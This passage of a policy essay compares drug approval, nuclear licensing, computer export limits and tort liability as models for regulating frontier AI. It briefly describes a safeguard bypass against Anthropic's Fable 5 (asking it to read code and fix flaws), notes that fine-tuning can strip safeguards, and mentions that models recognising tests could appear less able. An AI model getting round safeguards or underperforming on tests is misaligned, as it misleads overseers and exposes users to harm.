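Also in 1992, the FDA adopted accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can sell a drug based on a stand-in measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if it promises a later trial to show that patients benefit. Approval comes years sooner, but removing a drug that fails the later trial can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, the follow-up trial found that it did not work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

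Companies often fail to produce the evidence they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. A company will pay for trials to get a licence, but it is less keen to pay for them afterwards. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require follow-up trials to be under way before approval and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval.

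### How much did licensing raise the cost of nuclear power?

American reactor builders traditionally needed one licence to build and another to operate. The operating licence came after the owner had spent most of the money, so a late objection could be ruinous. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. Local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning, which delayed the full operating licence until 1989. By then the state and the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

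The Congressional Budget Office found that 75 nuclear reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times as much, on average, as their builders had first projected. Regulation was one cause. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed new requirements on plants that were half built, and crews had to redo finished work.

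How much safety regulation contributed to the rising cost of nuclear plants has long been disputed. In a 2020 study of five decades of cost data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. They also found that containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. But regulation may have caused some of the soft costs too, because workers sit idle and supervisors have more to do when a regulator changes a design during construction. Slower growth in electricity demand after 1973, higher interest rates and the many orders cancelled by utilities clearly contributed as well. South Korea also licenses reactors, and its costs fell as it built similar designs repeatedly.

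Licensing reform has not made American nuclear plants cheap. Since 1989, builders have been able to apply for a single combined licence before starting work. The first two reactors completed under this system, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 after a four-year review. Their builders expected to spend about 14 billion dollars, but the project took seven years longer than planned and cost about 35 billion. Much of the delay and extra cost came from an incomplete design, poor construction work and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse.

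The better argument that licensing locked in a mistake is about the choice of technology. The NRC wrote its detailed rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with another design had to ask for exemptions or wait for new rules. Even NuScale, an Oregon company with a small water-cooled design, spent more than 500 million dollars preparing its application. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Few newcomers can afford that, and if nobody builds a design, it has no operating record that might persuade a regulator to trust it.

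In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The new deadline limits the fees the commission may charge, so the agency bears the cost of delay, but a reactor is not automatically approved if the commission is late. The president also dismissed one of the five commissioners in June 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether faster approvals will reflect better procedure or weaker scrutiny. A reactor licensed in 2026 is unlikely to have a useful safety record before the mid-2030s.

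### Proposals to license AI models

The proposal that drew the most attention was *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies published in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They wanted a public process for setting safety standards, a requirement for developers to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement. They suggested it might apply to release and perhaps to training, but warned that it could favour established companies. A month later, workshops Toner helped run found that licensing was not feasible at the time, which did not surprise her.

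Carpenter and Ezell explain why drug-style approval might not be feasible for AI by listing the assumptions behind it. A molecule stays the same after approval, but anyone with access to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour with further training, and new software tools can give it new abilities. The regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. Requiring fresh approval for every altered model would delay repairs. If a company discovered that users could get round a safeguard and trained a better one, the public would remain exposed while the regulator reviewed the fix.

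Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. AI testers mostly search for failures people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. AI companies also receive little oversight. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no similar workforce exists for AI.

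Unlike a shelved drug, an unreleased AI model can do harm, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company. That is an argument for requiring a licence before training. But the authority would then have to decide before there is a model to test, so licensing would lose its main advantage, which is that it forces companies to produce evidence.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that licensing could work. Training the largest models is so expensive that few companies can do it, which makes those companies easier to watch, and computing providers may be able to detect large training runs. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. They suggest that regulators could use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, to learn how to define and test models before getting the power to block them. Learning this way can involve serious harm, as it did with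 drugs, where Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938 and 1962 only after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is risky if the worst harm from AI would be hard to escape.

### What happened in the United States in 2026

The American government has come closest to licensing AI models without passing a licensing law.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The president orders agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release |
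| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
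| July 8 | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| October 30 | The government refuses to release any record of the finished framework |

The White House order told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their skill at cyberattacks. Under the framework, companies could offer the government early access to a model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who try it next. As is usual for executive orders, it gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

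Ten days later the Commerce Department achieved much the same effect through export controls, which are laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed the safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

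The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Officials learned of the technique within three days of the launch, from a report by Amazon researchers. A formal licensing process based on the same tests would probably have approved the model too. This is a small piece of evidence for Wildavsky's view that people find most faults in a thing by using it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming,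 though Anthropic does not say how many. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

This account still doesn't show whether the mistake was releasing the model or restricting it. The testing centre's reported view of the old safeguards suggests that officials overreacted, but the company that reported this view also had the most to gain from it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. To judge the order, outsiders would also need to know what standard the officials applied and what changed their minds.

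The reversal was therefore quick, but the public learned very little from it. Anthropic is now drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such bypasses are. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do. If the scale had existed on June 12, the two sides could at least have argued about the same question.

OpenAI's case attracted less protest, perhaps because most users had never had access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month and that the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies in the preview. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want the practice to become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress suspects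 that the treatment of Anthropic made the request hard to refuse, but grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Twelve days is a short delay compared with those for drugs or reactors. But outsiders can't tell whether it prevented any harm, and it left no public record for later officials to learn from. The restriction also applied to only one American company while comparable tools were spreading by other routes. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the finished framework excludes open models, so it does not cover strong Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.

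Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and then sued for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what officials withheld. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. A draft executive order, also seven pages, is the only listed record on the government's legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access. The government's stated reasons for withholding the records are national security, commercial secrets and the privacy of its own deliberations.

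Some of that secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tasks in the test would help developers train for it and might help hackers. It is harder to see why the procedure's rules must also be secret. Conner notes that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. If officials choose the threshold badly, only they and companies that depend on their goodwill can notice.

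### Terms that make a licence easier to correct

A provisional licence lets a company release a product on limited evidence and requires more evidence later. This suits AI because much of the evidence about a model comes from its use. But a provisional licence can be hard to withdraw. The FDA had to fight to end its conditional approval of Makena. A licence that expired on a set date would put that burden on the company. For example, an AI developer might receive permission to offer a model to a limited number of users for six months, and lose that permission automatically unless it published the agreed results. This works only for models that the developer can switch off, which excludes open-weight models.

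A deadline limits the harm done by an authority that is slow or short of staff, but the law must also specify what happens when the deadline passes. Suppose developers submit 15 models in a year, the authority can review only 10, and one in ten is dangerous. If a missed deadline means approval, the five unreviewed models are released, and on average 4.5 of them are safe and 0.5 are dangerous. If it means refusal, all five stay off the market. Default approval is better only if releasing a dangerous model does less than nine times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That may well be true when the models at issue write slightly better code, but not when they could help someone start a pandemic.

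Deadlines can also distort reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Under the pre-1962 rule, a drug was approved by default if the FDA missed its deadline, and thalidomide stayed out of American pharmacies because one reviewer kept restarting the review period. The 2025 nuclear order may be a better model for dangerous products, because the agency loses money when it is late but the reactor still needs a decision. The June 2026 AI order sets a 30-day window but doesn't specify a decision at the end of it.

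Publishing reasons would help most with wrong refusals, which otherwise leave little trace. For decades the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential. Agency staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that the companies had disclosed only about 14 percent of the agency's points. Investors and patients could not tell whether a drug had been refused for lack of evidence or because of a problem at the factory, and rival companies could repeat the same mistake. In 2025 the FDA began to publish the letters. An AI authority could do the same and black out the details that would help an attacker.

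An appeal gives someone other than the original official a chance to notice a mistake. Export controls are a poor basis for licensing because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing a model's parameters should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether parameters are speech. Appeals would have to be fast, because a company that wins after a year may find that nobody wants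 the model any more.

A second licensing body is another way to make refusals visible. Wardell could measure the drug lag only because Britain had its own regulator, and its different decisions let Americans see which drugs they were missing. Competition between regulators does not necessarily weaken their standards. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe once had easier drug approval than the United States and later moved towards the stricter American standard.

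Suppose three bodies judge models independently, and each wrongly refuses 20 percent of safe models and wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous ones. All three would refuse a safe model 0.8 percent of the time, but at least one would approve a dangerous model 27 percent of the time. If the company hosts the model itself and offers it only where it has approval, a wrong approval affects one place, and the other two bodies can learn from what happens there. If the company publishes the model's parameters, one wrong approval is enough to make it available everywhere.

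## Can a compute threshold be kept up to date?

Most AI safety laws use a compute threshold to define which models they cover, and any fixed threshold starts to go out of date almost immediately. American officials had the same problem with export limits on fast computers. They raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, but took more than ten years to replace a measure of speed that their own advisers had called poor.

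### What lawmakers count, and why

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and the threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text by the number of fragments in the training data, then by six. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per fragment, on 14.8 trillion fragments. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws and a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

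Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Using a lot of compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims.

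Neither advantage has much to do with danger. Computation is a stand-in for ability, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways it can be an inaccurate one. Better training methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also use more computation when people run the model, for instance by having it write fifty answers and keep the best, and none of that counts towards the training total. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one and gets comparable ability with much less computation. Further training of a finished model (fine-tuning) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, yet it can remove the model's safeguards.

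California's law deals with part of the last problem by requiring a developer to add its own later fine-tuning to the total. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used", so it probably doesn't cover a firm that downloads a model somebody else trained with 10^26 operations and retrains it with another 10^24.

### How fast 10^26 changes its meaning

Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Their data ended in 2023, so the current rate may be different. If it still holds, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^26 × 2^(−*m*/8) operations *m* months later. A natural date to count from is September 2025, when California's governor signed SB 53.

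| Date | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| September 2027 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| September 2028 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| September 2029 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The figure falls to 10^25 after about 27 months, so the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equals little more than two years of progress. The estimate is also very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. After two years, matching the old model might take a third of the original operations or less than a twenty-fifth. A legislature writing the decline into law in advance would not know which rate to use.

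Lawmakers might not know whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that better efficiency is an argument for both, and calls this a possible "regulatory dilemma". Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to catch every model above a certain level of ability, but raise it to catch only the few leading developers, because more companies pass any fixed threshold each year.

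*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds. The figures below are medians, with the 90 percent range in brackets for the higher threshold. The middle three figures for 10^25 follow from the forecast's growth rates.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 (12–38) |
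| 2027 | 117 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 (45–148) |

The first figure was close, since Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models have passed 10^26. If that is right, the forecast of 24 for 2026 is too high. But the leading companies rarely publish their compute totals, so outsiders mostly have to estimate them, and a miscount of this size would be hard to notice.

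A threshold of 10^26 could therefore be wrong in both directions by 2028. It might cover eighty models, many of them no longer remarkable, and miss a new one with abilities that only the largest models had in 2025. The first error will get more attention, because companies that are needlessly covered know it and can complain, while nobody has a similar reason to complain about a dangerous model below the threshold.

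### The export limits on fast computers

The United States has long required a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because a computer that forecasts the weather can also help to design weapons. In the 1990s officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the speed limit for unlicensed sales changed. The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers faced lower limits until 2000.

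| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so without these increases, many ordinary office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

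Congress slowed the increases. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to higher-risk countries. The president could raise that threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. President Clinton announced an increase to 12,500 MTOPS on February 1, 2000, and it took effect on August 14. Sixteen days later, he announced the next increase, to 28,000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October.

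The justifications were meant to show that each increase was safe, and Congress had its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), check them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report of August 2000 discussed 22 military uses of computers below the new limit, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172. It also found that the limit was easy to get around because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine.

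The 2002 increase had an even weaker basis. An association of computer companies had asked for it, and the government predicted that ten named manufacturers would soon be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors asked the manufacturers, only one of the ten was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied what foreign companies were selling because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The State Department replied that clusters had made the controls ineffective anyway, though a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not do everything a single fast machine could.

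Officials were mostly tracking which computers were on sale, not which were dangerous. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer. A computer like that was as useful to an aircraft designer in 2002 as it had been ten years earlier. The government had a decent reason to stop controlling such computers, since buyers could get them anywhere, but the military risk remained. AI regulators will also be tempted to treat a model as safe because it has become common.

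### Was the number or the metric harder to correct?

The metric was much harder to update than the threshold. In November 1995 a study commissioned by the Departments of Commerce and Defense concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. The government raised the threshold six more times before replacing MTOPS in April 2006.

One obstacle was the lack of an agreed replacement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that made the change, people had suggested alternatives since 1999, from counting processors to measuring how fast a machine moves data. All of them were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

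Congress had also written the old measure into the 1997 law. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, partly because there was no meaningful standard, but the law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. Computer controls were also part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that had 40 member countries by 2006. The United States had raised the threshold in 2002 without waiting for the other members, which did some diplomatic damage, but it took the new formula to them first, and they approved it in December 2005.

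The auditors deserve some credit for the change, since in 2000 they had recommended a panel of experts, which the Commerce Department convened in 2004. The resulting formula counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second. It multiplies them by 0.9 for vector computers, a specialised type valued in weapons research, and by 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

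This did not solve the problem of clusters, which people could build from ordinary parts. Officials stopped trying to control those machines and concentrated on special-order ones, where a licence could still make a difference. That was probably sensible, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine why officials had set the threshold at 0.75, because they had not recorded the steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed a licence with extensive conditions since 2002 could go to countries such as China without one.

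The threshold remained hard to update under the better metric. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it in December 2009. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) implemented many of that meeting's other decisions in September 2010, but this one had to wait until the president had reported to Congress. He reported in February 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) published the new rule that June, eighteen months after the agreement.

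Every change in the table raised the limit, as exporters wanted, so the changes are not evidence that officials could have lowered it if they had needed to. Officials can also forget to update copies of a number. A separate figure of 500 MTOPS, in a clause about how officials processed licence applications, stayed in the regulations because it was "repeatedly overlooked", according to the 2006 rule. The same could happen with AI thresholds, since three American states now have their own copies of 10^26.

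### Who can change the numbers in AI laws?

| Law | Training operations | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The Legislature |

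President Biden's order was the easiest to correct, because it told the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly and no legislature had to agree. It was also the easiest to remove, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, before the department had finished the reporting rule based on it.

The EU gives its Commission a similar power, but by statute. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to keep up with better algorithms or hardware, and Parliament or the member governments normally have three months to object. Exceeding the figure creates only a presumption that a model poses the risks the Act covers. The company can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can also designate a model below the figure.

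The Commission cannot change the decision to regulate models at all. Winter and Bullock think that decision has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one to which separate duties apply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this with another compute threshold. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent, so most modifications will fall well below the threshold.

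California's review of its threshold is only advisory, and any change needs a new bill. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies could tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could verify it. The department may propose a different number, and it may also propose a different measure, which the 1997 export law did not provide for.

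New York has moved its RAISE Act closer to California's text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version passed in 2025 treated a smaller model made by distillation as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on extracting another frontier model's abilities. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act and mentions only the 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model. Companies can now deal with the two states more easily, but New York seems to have lost its test for distillation, one of the best-known ways round a compute threshold.

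Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under the act. Such power normally lets an agency fill in what a statute leaves open, but not replace a number the statute sets.

### The $100 million test in SB 1047

Winter and Bullock's main example of a threshold that would have become outdated comes from SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was among the best in the world. The company had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Winter and Bullock argue that if the bill had become law, its definition would have been more or less obsolete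 within months, and correcting it would have taken another bill.

The cost test was probably meant to reassure start-ups and other small firms that the law would never apply to them. Earlier versions of the bill had no such test and left more of the definition to a regulator. A committee of the California State Assembly proposed letting a new state office update the definition from 2027. The final bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from that year, but it would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million. Small firms can rely more on a promise that no official can withdraw, so the inflexibility was partly intentional.

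The example is a little weaker than it looks. The $6 million leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. V3 would also have fallen below the bill's other threshold, 10^26 operations, and the EU's threshold, so the problem isn't limited to thresholds based on cost. The bill would still have covered the most expensive American models. But it covered only models that met both thresholds, so a developer could escape if either one went out of date. A law that covers models meeting either threshold is less likely to become outdated, although it will also cover more small firms by accident.

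### Other ways to decide who is covered

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models and update the definition, though they accept that American courts have become less willing to let Congress hand over such decisions. The export limits suggest that an agency might also change the threshold without adequate reasons. The president had to justify each increase in those limits, but the increases took effect even though the auditors repeatedly found the reasons inadequate. An agency could also use its discretion to target a particular company. If a developer the government disliked were about to release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, officials could lower the threshold to 8 × 10^25 the week before.

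A legislature could limit that danger by letting the agency move the number only between, say, 10^25 and 10^27, and requiring it to publish its reasons and give 60 days' notice. Developers would lose some certainty but could still plan for the lower figure. This would not help if computation stopped being a useful measure, and the MTOPS history suggests that lawmakers should expect this. So the agency would also need some power to propose a new measure, which could perhaps take effect unless the legislature voted against it.

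A law could also set a threshold that moves automatically, such as by covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This rule gives officials no discretion to abuse, but a developer cannot be sure whether the law will cover its model, because a rival's training run can move the threshold. If the largest run went from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, a company with a model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though its model was as dangerous as before.

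Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid that problem. The White House's June 2026 order sets one using a classified test of hacking skill. However, a company learns whether it is covered only after paying to train the model, and if the test is secret, it may not understand why. Models that recognise tests could also appear less able than they are. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using computation as a first filter, then examining the models it catches more closely. This is cheaper than testing every model, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that the filter misses.

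In 2025 Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of regulating particular models. Such a law would not need to decide when a modified model counts as new, and it could cover everything a company does, including its distilled models and its heavy use of computation after training. California and New York partly take this approach. Both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York used a test based on computing before the amendment. But a company must still have trained a 10^26 model to be covered at all, so the revenue test narrows these laws without fixing the threshold.

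Revenue is easy to check and hard for officials to manipulate, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. Research spending is a better measure, although companies have some freedom in what they call research, and a law would have to define the term. Either test would miss a small group that had found a much cheaper method. Neither would reliably cover a model once its developer publishes the parameters, because the people who then retrain it may earn and spend far too little for the law to apply to them.

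## Does liability teach developers and courts fast enough?

Under liability law, injured people can sue whoever they hold responsible, even if the model falls below any compute threshold and no legislature foresaw the danger. But somebody has to be hurt first, and developers and courts may learn late. One American company changed its product two years after a customer's death, but makers of asbestos insulation lost their first big case 75 years after a factory inspector described the harm.

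### What a lawsuit can teach

Suppose a man dies after a chatbot tells him to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, his family must prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it causes however careful it was, but American courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as blasting. Under product liability, which applies to sellers of defective goods, the family might show that a safer design was available or that the chatbot needed a warning. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

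In principle, a lawsuit can carry out all four steps of error correction. The family notices the harm. The court makes the company hand over emails and test results, which help show the cause. The company pays a verdict or settlement and changes the product to avoid paying again. Insurers then raise premiums for other firms that do the same thing.

The three rules produce different amounts of information. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, mainly defends negligence. One advantage of negligence is that a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must investigate how the company weighed its risks, and the findings often become public. When a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. He expects plaintiffs to keep investigating even then, because evidence of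 recklessness raises the damages. The suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in April 2025, fits this prediction. His family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, while OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

Liability scores well on decentralised experimentation because many courts can try different answers to the same question and nobody needs permission to sue or to release a product. It scores less well on reversibility because, although later judges can narrow a precedent and legislatures can override it, neither change brings back a company that went bankrupt under it.

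### Seventy-five years of warnings about asbestos

According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured people wherever it hung in workroom air. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that in 1918 doctors published X-ray evidence of disease in 15 people, and that American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to insure asbestos workers. A foreman in Massachusetts filed the first official American compensation claim in 1927.

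The first major victory over asbestos manufacturers came in September 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the family of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker. The court held that the manufacturers should have warned him. American asbestos use peaked that year at nearly a million tons, according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2017). It then fell sharply, though partly because of stricter workplace rules.

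Asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, by which time a worker may have left the job. Workers' compensation laws gave injured employees modest payments but generally stopped them from suing their employers. Manufacturers also hid evidence of the danger. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest of them, settled eleven suits for a total of $30,000 on condition that the workers' lawyer bring no more. Other lawyers did not obtain letters from the 1930s in which executives discussed keeping the disease out of a trade magazine until 1977. Insurers had noticed the danger by about 1920, but they responded by refusing to cover workers, which gave manufacturers little reason to change.

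Once asbestos claims began to succeed, there were more than the companies could pay. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat reports that payments to its victims did not resume until 1995. The economist Michelle White counted 85 corporate bankruptcies by the early 2000s. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that there were about 730,000 claimants through 2002 and that the litigation cost $70 billion. Claimants received only about 42 cents of each dollar spent (*RAND study finds 730,000 asbestos claims, many claimants unimpaired*, Liability and Insurance Week, 2005).

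The asbestos suits also became a less accurate guide to who had done wrong, and a company that pays regardless of how badly it behaved learns little about what to do differently. In the Los Angeles Times article *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread*, Deborah Hensler, who worked on RAND's studies of the litigation in 1982 and again twenty years later, said the early cases had shown other companies that such behaviour could bankrupt them. By 2002, she thought, legal costs and payments to people without serious injuries were taking money from cancer victims.

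### A verdict that changed a product within months

Betty O'Gilvie of Kansas died of toxic shock syndrome in April 1983 after using Playtex tampons made with a highly absorbent fibre. In 1985 a jury awarded her family about $1.5 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge offered to reduce the punitive damages if Playtex took the product off the market. Playtex did so within months, about two years after the death, and the judge reduced them to $1.35 million. An appeals court restored the full $10 million in 1987, partly because companies might otherwise keep selling a dangerous product until they lost a case.

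Toxic shock develops within days, which makes its cause much easier to find than the cause of asbestos-related disease. Federal health investigators had already linked the illness to tampons in 1980, so the court did not have to discover the danger. Playtex could also drop one fibre and go on selling tampons, whereas the asbestos companies' main product was asbestos itself.

Most large product suits take longer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2024), followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation typically lasted about seven years, during which a company being sued introduced about 40 percent fewer new products of the kind at issue. Launches recovered soon after the cases ended, and devices introduced later had fewer and less severe problems. Galasso and Luo also found that public access to accident reports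 significantly affected how likely people were to sue, which is one reason compulsory incident reports matter for liability.

### How lawsuits cut off the supply of implant materials

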